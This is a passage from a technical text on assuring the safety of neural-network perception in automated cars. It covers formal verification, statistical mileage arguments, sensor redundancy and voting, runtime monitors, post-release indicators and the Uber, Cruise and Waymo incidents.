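The most common property is local robustness. Let *x*₀ be an image that the network correctly assigns to class *c*, and let *f*ⱼ(*x*) be the network's score for class *j* on image *x*. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ with radius ε if

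*f*꜀(*x*) > *f*ⱼ(*x*) for every other class *j* and every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε

‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If these values run from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

No one can test all these images, so verifiers use a method called bound propagation, which calculates with ranges. They start with the lowest and highest value of each pixel, work out the lowest and highest output of each neuron in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the scores.

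In the earlier two-neuron network, *x* can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. This range allows a negative score, so the proof fails. But the range is too wide, because an image can't be both brighter and darker, so the two neurons can never both output 1. The verifier therefore splits the problem at *x* = 0. In each half, one neuron outputs 0 and the score lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The score is positive in both halves, so the network finds the pedestrian for every *x* in the range.

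This splitting is called branch and bound. A large network may need splits at many neurons, and each split can double the number of cases, which is why verifiers run out of time. The best tools track how each neuron depends on the input, which gives tighter ranges and so reduces the number of splits.

### What verifiers can handle

In the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won in 2025, when the competition had 25 sets of problems, compared with 30 in 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

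The 94% success rate overstates progress in verification, because almost a third of the problems concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties checked on it let only a single pixel vary. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a problem is tractable.

Results for one family of image classifiers are more informative. Their developers had trained them specifically to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images, all only 32 by 32 pixels:

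| Radius ε | Network | Correctly classified | Correct and proven robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for the larger radius get more than 40% of the images wrong even without any disturbance, so making them provably robust greatly reduced their accuracy. Detectors are even harder to verify. The competition's version of YOLO, a well-known family of object detectors, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. The tools have to prove that at least one box still finds the object with enough confidence. The city car needs a similar proof, but a one-megapixel camera delivers about 370 times as many pixels.

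Even a successful proof may have little relevance to driving. Hawkins and colleagues point out that users who know a network is robust to pixel changes of less than 0.06 on one image still don't know how it copes with rain. Researchers have tried to state properties in physical terms, but the ranges are tiny. In one set of problems, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A proof for one image also doesn't apply to images of a different street. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks recognises 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test includes only types of sign used in both countries.

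Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The competition includes 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. A verifier can prove a property for a whole range of situations, such as that the network always advises a weak left turn within that range. When researchers first checked these properties, some took days. The competition now allows the tools just under two minutes for each.

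Another approach is to put a second network in front of the first to generate its images. In one set of problems, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier checks whether the first network's estimate stays close to that distance. The combined system has only five inputs, one of which is a distance in the real world. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it depends on another model of the context.

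Verifiers can also produce errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also treat the network's calculations as exact, but a real chip rounds its numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. A team that relies on a proof should therefore also test the network on the chip in the car.

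### From the network to what the machine does

VNN-COMP concerns what a network outputs for given inputs. In a car, the output also affects the next input, because braking changes what the camera records. Sasaki (2026) describes a complementary competition for such closed loops, in which a network helps control a moving system.

Peper and colleagues analyse a loop that also includes perception. A network estimates the machine's state from an image, and a controller acts on the estimate. Nobody can write down exactly how the images arise, so the researchers measure the network's errors and work with those:

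1. They divide the machine's possible states into tiles. For the city car, a tile might cover one metre of distance to the pedestrian and 2 km/h of speed. They collect many estimates in each tile and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each size of error.
2. They combine these intervals with the known controller and the laws of motion in an interval Markov decision process. This model lists the tiles the machine can reach next and gives a range for each probability. A program called a model checker then assumes the worst case within the ranges and returns the lowest probability that the machine does what it should.
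3. They collect data in the place where the machine will work, and calculate how probable it is that the error rates there lie within the intervals.

The first two steps give a guarantee with one probability inside another:

P( P(a run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability covers chance during operation, and the outer one covers the possibility that the researchers happened to collect misleading data. To be more confident in the data, they have to widen the intervals, which lowers the safety they can guarantee.

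In the first case study, a simulated agent with no camera has to use noisy estimates of a target's position to reach it within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates in each, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the starting corner and 0.84 from a point near the target. These bounds are conservative. In a related experiment, the probability guaranteed by the model checker was only 0.58, but every run succeeded in all four sets of 1,000.

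The researchers then shifted the estimates to imitate a new environment. Without a shift, the probability that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. With large shifts, which reduced the success rate to about 50% or less, that probability was zero every time. They left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether those fell outside the model, though a manufacturer would probably want to know about those cases. The figures are medians over all tiles, so the model could be badly wrong in almost half of the tiles without affecting the result.

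The second study uses the toy car and its camera images. The car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. With 1,008 tiles, the researchers report a guaranteed probability of 0.9991 that a car already close to the top and moving at or near full speed reaches the top within 200 steps. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation, because finer tiles make the model larger and coarser ones make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

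The method also assumes that the detector's errors are independent from one image to the next, so for the city car it would underestimate the danger to a woman in a dark coat whom the detector misses in one image after another.

### The claim for the city car

If the city car's detector passes its tests, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the detector, with these weights, meets its requirement by missing fewer than one encounter in 200 at the specified distance, for encounters like those in the verification data. The team can also report that the miss rate stays within the limit up to a stated amount of blur, and that a search of a stated length found no simulated collision the car had room to avoid. Formal proofs would probably add little for a network of this size.

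All of these methods assume that the requirement and the labels are correct. If nobody labelled the wheelchair users, a verifier might prove that the detector still misses them under every change of up to ε to the input.

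## Redundancy and the estimation of residual risk

The city car's detector is allowed to miss one encounter in 200 because the human driver seldom overlooks a pedestrian. A car that drives itself has no such backup, so its failures must be much rarer, and very rare failures are hard to measure.

### How many miles it would take

The obvious test is to let the car drive and count its crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far it would have to go. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the same arithmetic as for encounters without a miss, the cars would have to cover 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years, and a single death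 would mean driving further. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less serious events and harder questions:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, without a single failure, that the rate is no higher than with human drivers | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
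| Show that the rate is 20% lower than with human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the cars really are that much safer. The fleet would need about 500 years to meet these requirements for deaths.

The 2020 paper *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based such figures on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection holds for much safer cars. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula behind the last row would give only 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The 275 million miles do not depend on the normal distribution, though, and the 11 billion would include almost 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work.

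### What driverless fleets have shown since

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
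| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the true reduction lies between about 85% and 99% if the human figure is exact. So there is now enough mileage to support a claim about serious crashes, at least for this fleet on these streets.

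It cannot yet do the same for deaths alone, which the table combines with serious injuries. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. That distance is just short of the 275 million miles needed even if no deaths occur.

These are the company's own figures, and the human rates are partly estimates. Waymo excludes motorways from the human rates, adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked earlier data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts only crashes that people would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the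 difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin.

All this evidence came from cars already carrying passengers. A manufacturer needs evidence before release, and it can't simply assume that miles driven with old software count for new software. A researcher who had reworked the RAND calculation adds, in the system safety mailing list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody develops a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. How much confidence safe driving adds depends heavily on this earlier confidence, which engineers can build by measuring the parts of a car and calculating how their failures combine.

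### BMW's hazard scenarios

BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method. Moritz Werling works at BMW, and his co-authors Rainer Faller, Wolfgang Betz and Daniel Straub come from two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich. All four therefore either built the system or worked with people who did. They warn that they chose their figures for clarity, which makes the figures somewhat less realistic.

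The team first decides how much risk is acceptable. Injuries of each severity must be rarer when the system drives than when humans do, by some safety margin. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, so the system must cause fewer.

The team then lists hazard scenarios, which are traffic situations in which the wrong behaviour could hurt someone. For short events, it estimates the risk of each as

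injuries per hour = how often the scenario occurs × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Some scenarios need no safety measure. A tree might fall into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times per billion hours. If the car never reacted and one such crash in ten caused severe injuries, this would add 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, which the team accepts. If a risk is too high, the team either changes the product, for instance by leaving out automatic lane changes, or writes a safety requirement.

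One scenario that needs a requirement is a partly blocked lane. The vehicle ahead swerves around another stopped between two lanes, and the BMW suddenly has an obstacle in front of it. In the example, this happens once every 50 hours. If the car doesn't react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal, which makes two fatal crashes per 1,000 hours. The team allows one fatal crash per billion hours in this scenario, so the system may fail in only one encounter in 2 million. To show this directly, testers would have to repeat the manoeuvre about 2 million times without a failure.

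### Two votes out of three

The framework uses redundancy: several parts can do the same job, so the failure of one does not lead to a crash. In the simplified design, radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner) each form a separate channel. Each channel tracks objects with its own neural network, trained on separately collected data, and requests emergency braking if the car gets too close to something. The car brakes if at least two of the three channels request it. A different part of the software handles normal driving, and the channels' requests matter only when that part does not react strongly enough.

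For example, in 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the first sensor misses nobody, the second misses one person and the third misses two. Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rate of a sensor with *k* misses in *n* encounters as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). They initially treat every miss rate as equally likely and then update with the data, so a sensor with no misses still gets an estimate above zero. The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.

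The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same person. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

The last term is a correction, because the case in which all three miss would otherwise be counted three times instead of once. If testers treated the car as a black box and counted only whether it braked, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Knowing the design therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

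The figure of 0.000011 is an average estimate, which is less cautious than a 95% limit like the 3/*n* bound used for the detector. If each sensor were as bad as its own 95% limit allows, the result would be about 0.00006. That is pessimistic, since all three are unlikely to be so bad at once, but it shows how much uncertainty remains after 1,000 encounters.

Requiring two votes out of three is a compromise between missing people and braking needlessly. If a single request were enough, the car would miss someone only when all three sensors did, about six times in a billion encounters. But a phantom pedestrian in any channel would stop the car. If each sensor reported a phantom in one of every 1,000 situations, the car would brake needlessly in about three situations per 1,000, compared with three per million under the voting rule.

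### From experiments to a simulation

A sensor that detects an obstacle late may still let the car slow down before the impact. For the blocked lane, the team therefore measures the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle, not just whether it does. It also has to find out what this distance depends on.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily an experiment can miss an effect when it changes one factor at a time. A team suspects four influences: how far the obstacle sticks out, its angle, the car's speed, and rain. It first changes them one at a time, in 100 runs on a test track, and concludes that the angle doesn't matter. It then tries all 16 combinations of high and low values, in 96 runs, and finds that the angle does matter. Werling and colleagues had generated the data from a formula in which the angle has no effect at low speed and a large one at high speed. The first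 experiment could not detect this effect because it varied the angle only at low speed.

Next, the team puts everything into a stochastic simulation, a program that runs the scenario many times with randomly drawn values. Each run goes roughly like this:

1. The program draws the car's speed and the position, angle and type of the obstacle from distributions fitted to data from customers' cars. Values that tend to occur together in the data also do so in the simulation.
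2. It draws a detection distance for each channel, given those values.
3. It works out how far from the obstacle each channel requests braking, and takes the middle of the three distances, because that is where the second vote arrives.
4. It calculates the speed at impact, if there is one, and from that the probability of an injury.

Over 100,000 runs, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 in 100,000 encounters, give or take 1.1. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1,120 injuries per billion hours. The limit for the entire system was 150, so the design fails on this scenario alone.

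Sensitivity analysis shows what to change by measuring how strongly the estimated risk responds to each input. In the example, the car's speed has the largest effect, because a faster car detects the obstacle later and takes longer to stop. More accurate brake control would hardly help. The team could speed up the channels by removing a filter, but the filter prevents needless braking. It could also lower the system's maximum speed, but then customers could use the system less often. The data show that obstacles of this kind usually come from a congested lane next to the car, so the team instead limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it.

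The process repeats in rounds, as the validation triangle requires, but each round ends with a number, which makes it easier for two reviewers to see where they disagree. The number is only an estimate for the scenarios somebody listed. It also excludes programming errors, because there is no generally accepted way to assign software a failure rate. The framework relies on the methods of ISO 26262 for those errors. Werling and colleagues say that the real system performs as expected on the road, but they publish no figures to show this.

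### When the sensors fail together

The voting calculation multiplies miss rates, which is correct only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that once in 10,000 encounters something blinds all three at the same moment, perhaps a truck that throws up a wall of slush. The car then fails with probability

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000011 ≈ 0.00011

The failure rate is ten times higher than before, and the shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Better sensors would barely help, because even if each were perfect apart from the shared cause, the car would still fail once in 10,000 encounters.

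The testers would probably not have noticed the shared cause, because there is only about a 10% chance that it occurs even once in 1,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, they would need 300,000 encounters without it, which is more data than the redundant design was supposed to save.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that multiplying the failure rates of several versions of a program makes them look extremely reliable together, but tests of any practical length cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates. The same applies to neural networks, so a team has to argue for independence mostly from how the redundant channels work and how they were built.

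A shared cause can make joint misses much more common even if it only partly degrades each sensor. Suppose each of three sensors misses 0.2% of pedestrians, and all the misses happen in the 2% of encounters with heavy spray, where each sensor misses one person in ten. Even if the sensors fail independently within the spray, at least two miss the same person in 2.8% of those encounters, or 0.056% of all encounters. Using only the average miss rates and assuming independence would give 0.0012%, almost 50 times too low.

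If the team knows about the spray, it can correct for the effect as it did for rainy nights. The framework does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which others, with a probability distribution for each. Its examples of shared influences include stationary objects, which both radar and lidar sometimes fail to separate from the background, and rain, which shortens the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle and lengthens its stopping distance.

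Unknown influences remain a problem, and using three sensors makes the representativeness challenge that Poddey and colleagues describe harder to meet, because the 1,000 encounters have to represent the conditions that are difficult for each sensor, in the right combinations.

Measured correlations between channels would help, but they are hard to get for complete failures, where they matter most. Werling and colleagues report that position and speed errors are correlated within a camera's tracking, and that sensor performance depends strongly on the scenario. They don't give a measured rate at which two channels miss the same object. Statistical models of joint failures exist, but the paper notes that complete failures are too rare to estimate how strongly they depend on each other. Detection distances are easier to compare, because every successful run produces one for each channel. If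 two channels tend to detect objects late in the same runs, they may also fail together. But channels whose detection distances look unrelated in ordinary runs could still fail together in slush.

### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 also gives credit for redundancy through ASIL decomposition, which lets engineers split a strict safety requirement between redundant parts and develop each part to a lower level. For example, two parts developed to ASIL B can together fulfil an ASIL D requirement. The parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must fulfil the original requirement by itself.

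For hand-written software, it seems reasonable to develop each of two redundant components less strictly than a single one. Suppose a city car's automatic brake must never act above 50 km/h. If different teams write two programs, each with its own speed sensor, either program can enforce that rule alone, so a mistake in one does no harm.

A learned channel usually can't fulfil the second condition. In the BMW example, the car must avoid colliding with the vehicle blocking its lane, a requirement rated ASIL B. Each channel sometimes overlooks that vehicle even when its hardware and software work as designed, so none meets the requirement alone. Three such channels may be much safer together than one good channel, but Werling and colleagues conclude that each must keep the original ASIL B rating, and they regard this as a limitation of the standard. The vote is a few lines of ordinary code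 that engineers can review and test in the usual way.

Judging whether two learned channels are independent enough is also hard. The city car's team might train a second neural network with a different architecture and require only one of the two to find a pedestrian. Both would receive images from the same camera through the same dirty windscreen, so the second network would do little to help detect a woman in a dark coat whom the camera barely records. If both sets of labels also left out wheelchair users, both networks would probably miss them. A radar would add more because it doesn't depend on light, but it could also miss wheelchair users if its developers trained it on labels with the same omission. A different kind of sensor protects against physical causes of failure, and separate training data protect against accidental flaws in one data set, but neither protects against an assumption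 that all the developers shared.

### Redundancy inside one network

Newer perception systems often combine their sensors inside a single network, which leaves no separate channels for voting. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep some redundancy within a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Each sensor has its own encoder, which turns raw measurements into a list of numbers. The encoders feed a shared internal representation, from which other parts of the network produce bounding boxes or driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar's encoder should still supply enough information for the car to continue with reduced performance.

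Kirchner and colleagues compare the separate encoders to the independent parts in ASIL decomposition, and the mixing of their outputs to a vote. The second comparison is weak. In a vote, one wrong channel cannot outweigh two right ones, and anyone can verify this from the voting rule. A transformer learns from data how much weight to give each sensor, and nothing in the proposal prevents a camera encoder with badly wrong output from distorting the result. Everything after the encoders is also shared, so an error there affects how data from all the sensors is processed.

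The outlined implementation makes the camera and lidar even less independent. It projects the lidar's measurements onto the camera image, fills in the gaps and passes the combined data through one standard image transformer. A calibration error could misplace the lidar's measurements in the image, and a weakness in the transformer would affect the processing of data from both sensors.

Kirchner and colleagues present a concept without measurements and leave the question of how to verify independence to future work. A team could start by covering the camera, or feeding it false images, and measuring how many pedestrians the network still detects. Such tests would show how well the car copes with the failures the team thought of, but they would not justify multiplying the two sensors' miss rates.

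## Monitoring during operation and after release

A runtime monitor checks a learned component or its input images, and overrides the component or triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. Its task is narrower than that of a redundant channel, which has to find pedestrians itself. Engineers can often write such a monitor by hand and develop it under ISO 26262 like any other software, which makes monitoring attractive when nobody can fully check the network itself.

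### How much a monitor can take over

Like the other safeguards that Hawkins and colleagues take into account, a monitor can lower the requirement on a learned component. How far depends on the share of dangerous failures it catches early enough for the car to respond. If the whole function may fail at a rate *L*, and the monitor deals with a share *c* of the network's failures, the network may fail at a rate of

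*L* / (1 − *c*)

The city car's detector is allowed to miss 0.5% of encounters. With a monitor that catches 90% of the misses, it would be allowed to miss 5%. Unless the monitor catches every dangerous failure (*c* = 1), the team still has to show that the network meets the remaining safety requirement.

A simple monitor works best when the danger lies in a command, because a program can check a command against a limit. For example, a monitor could end all automatic braking after one second. If the detector reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, the car would lose at most about 29 km/h each time, which would give a van behind it a better chance of avoiding a collision. But the car needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, so the monitor would also release the brakes while the car was still moving towards a real pedestrian.

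If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no command to limit. A monitor that caught every miss would have to find pedestrians more reliably than the detector does, so the team could use that monitor as the detector instead.

### What monitors check

Some monitors use plausibility limits to reject physically impossible outputs. For example, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output for a few frames, the system should ignore the gap, since people cannot vanish. This helps only if the detector has already found the pedestrian.

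Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing each new image with the training data. One common design records the values that the network's inner neurons take on the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces values far from these. It might well detect the first snowfall, but it would be less likely to detect a dark coat at dusk, because the training images contain many coats and many dusk scenes but too few that combine the two. The alarm may also go off when the network is correct, for example when it has drawn an accurate box around a man in a carnival costume.

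A monitor can also use the network's own confidence score, but networks are sometimes confident and wrong. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, call this a silent failure, because nothing crashes and no error code reaches the rest of the system. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore use evidence from outside the network. Their self-parking car measures conditions such as rain, fog and light as it drives. It enters them in a Bayesian network together with what the developers know about data quality, the model's robustness and how thorough the tests were. The Bayesian network estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly, with a variance that shows how uncertain the estimate is. In heavy rain the estimate can fall even while the detector's own confidence stays high. The estimate can't account for conditions that were left out of the Bayesian network.

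### A monitor built from formal rules

Yang and Wang check the detector's outputs against rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured values may change over time. One of their rules is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F₍₀,₀.₁₎(conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F means "at some point within the stated interval". The rule requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second whenever an object it classifies as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away. A program translates such rules into a small monitor. In the trial, the monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

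The trial took place in a simulator and used a slightly different rule, which required the confidence to exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames within 30 metres. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult ones, the detector failed the safety requirement in 31 runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

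In one of the failures, the car turned into a low sun and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor flagged this because someone close to the car had disappeared from the detections without leaving the area. In another, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The monitor raised an alarm even though the detector never lost the person, so the counted "failures" were not all equally dangerous.

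In the two cases that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the rule did not cover statues. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A car on the street could not check this rule as written because, unlike the simulator, it has no record of which objects are real pedestrians.

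The figure of 93.5% is also rough because it is based on only 31 failures. The true detection rate for such failures could be as low as 79%.

### How often an alarm is right

A monitor with good detection and false-alarm rates can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is outside the context the team designed for. The monitor recognises 95% of these frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. The share of alarms that are right is

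(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. At ten frames a second, the monitor would raise about 34 correct alarms and 1,800 false ones every hour. That is one false alarm every two seconds. A driver who received them all would stop paying attention within a minute.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. The team could wait for five alarms in a row before acting. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, five in a row would occur only about once every 90 hours, but a strange reflection that triggers one alarm will often trigger the next four as well.

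The result depends on how common unfamiliar frames are. If it starts to snow and half of all frames are outside the context, 95% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. A test with equal numbers of ordinary and difficult scenes therefore makes a monitor look far more trustworthy than it is on an average day.

Yang and Wang calculate that after 100 ordinary runs without a false alarm, the monitor's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. If the detector fails in one run out of 1,000 in normal use, only about 2.5% of the alarms from a monitor with that rate would be correct. To show that at least half the alarms are correct, Yang and Wang would need about 3,200 ordinary runs without a false alarm.

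### After the alarm

An alarm also has to come in time. If a monitor takes half a second to register that the city car's detector has lost a pedestrian, the car travels another 7 metres. On a wet street, that leaves 20 metres instead of the 27 the car needs to stop, so it would hit her even though the monitor detected the failure.

Yang and Wang list several possible responses. The car can make a controlled emergency stop. It can switch to a backup, preferably a simpler one without a learned component. Or it can carry on with less risk by slowing down, leaving a longer gap and alerting the driver.

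Stopping is usually the obvious choice for a robot arm behind a fence, but a car that stops suddenly on a clear motorway may be hit from behind, and a stopped car can block other people. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*).

Handing control to a person can fail when the person has too little time to respond. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. This is reasonable at dusk, because the light fades slowly. At the entrance to an unlit tunnel, the driver would have only a second or two to take over, which is too short for someone whose attention has wandered.

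### From one car to a fleet

Stage 6 of AMLAS covers integrating a verified model into a car. Engineers install the model on its final hardware, connect it to the sensors and the rest of the system, and check that it runs fast enough. They also keep an erroneous behaviour log, which lists ways the model's inputs, outputs and internal states could go wrong. They predict these errors from earlier tests and then add to the list. The safety case has to support the claims that the car can detect any of these errors that could violate a safety requirement and that it has an acceptable response. The team also has to justify its claim that it has identified enough of the possible errors.

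They then test the whole system in realistic scenarios. Testing can start in a simulator, perhaps with real hardware attached, and continue with trained drivers on a test track. They can also use shadow deployment, where the new system runs in real traffic without controlling the vehicle, which a proven system drives.

All of this happens before release, but the AMLAS argument also includes the claim that the component's behaviour continues to meet its requirements in service. Hawkins and colleagues say that a complete safety case needs evidence for this claim, but refer readers to other guidance on how to provide it.

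A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement from operation, with a threshold, that is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. An assumption monitor can supply the measurement. If it crosses the threshold, the team has to treat the claim as doubtful. The term comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products.

The obvious indicator for the city car is its rate of avoidable collisions, which the manufacturer limited to one per 100 million kilometres. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a year. At the permitted rate, the fleet would have ten such collisions a year. If the true rate were twice as high, the manufacturer would expect 1.7 collisions in the first month instead of 0.8, which is too small a difference to detect. The manufacturer therefore needs indicators that change sooner, and the car's existing monitors for hard braking and automatic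 stops could provide them within days.

Missed pedestrians are harder to count, because there is no obvious trigger for storing images when the detector reports nobody. The city car could save its images whenever the driver brakes hard and the detector has reported no one. This would show the manufacturer which people the driver saw but the detector missed. However, the system is meant to protect people the driver overlooks, and if the detector missed them too, the manufacturer would still learn about them mostly from accident reports.

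### What to check again after retraining

AMLAS applies stage 6 to updates as well as to the first release. After retraining a network, the team has to repeat the verification on data that the developers have not learned from in the meantime, and rerun the timing tests on the car's own chip. It also has to check everything that relied on the old network's particular mistakes.

Retraining a detector can make a car less safe if the monitor then catches a smaller share of the detector's misses. Suppose the old detector misses a person in 5% of encounters, mostly because the bounding box flickers, and the monitor catches 90% of these misses. The car then fails in 0.5% of encounters. The retrained detector misses only 2%, but in a larger share of those misses the person never gets a box at all, so the monitor catches only half. The car now fails in 1% of encounters, twice as often as before, even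 though the detector has improved on every chart the developers look at.

The same can happen with any part that uses the network's output, including parts that nobody has changed for years. This makes it hard to limit repeat tests to the component that changed. Shadow deployment helps because the team can look at every moment when the old and new versions would have acted differently.

### Tempe and San Francisco

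In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road elsewhere than at marked crossings.

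When the software did recognise the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms and relied on the operator to act in the meantime, but she had been looking at her phone.

An object that changes class several times within a few seconds is implausible, and a simple monitor could have used that signal to slow the car. Uber could also review how its operators behaved on the road but, according to the NTSB, rarely did. After the crash, the company kept an object's history when its class changed, removed the one-second delay, left the car manufacturer's own emergency braking switched on and put a second operator back in each car.

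In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, its fallback for such cases, dragging her about 20 feet. Remaining stopped would have been much safer than this more elaborate response.

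A side camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

### School buses

Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In late 2025 this feature led its taxis to drive past school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and a stop arm extended. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way. Waymo does not say in the filing whether the new prediction method was learned, but this is the effect described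 above, in which a change to one part of a system makes an unchanged part dangerous.

Waymo's monitoring worked fairly quickly. The release went into wide use in mid-September, and the first known event, found through field monitoring, happened on 22 September. In October, engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which the cars passed school buses. That rate was in effect an SPI. Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and later formally recalled all 3,067 cars. However, Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, all from after 22 September. The regulator had opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

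No collisions resulted, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers, but an overall rate can easily be low even when the cars repeatedly make the same serious mistake.

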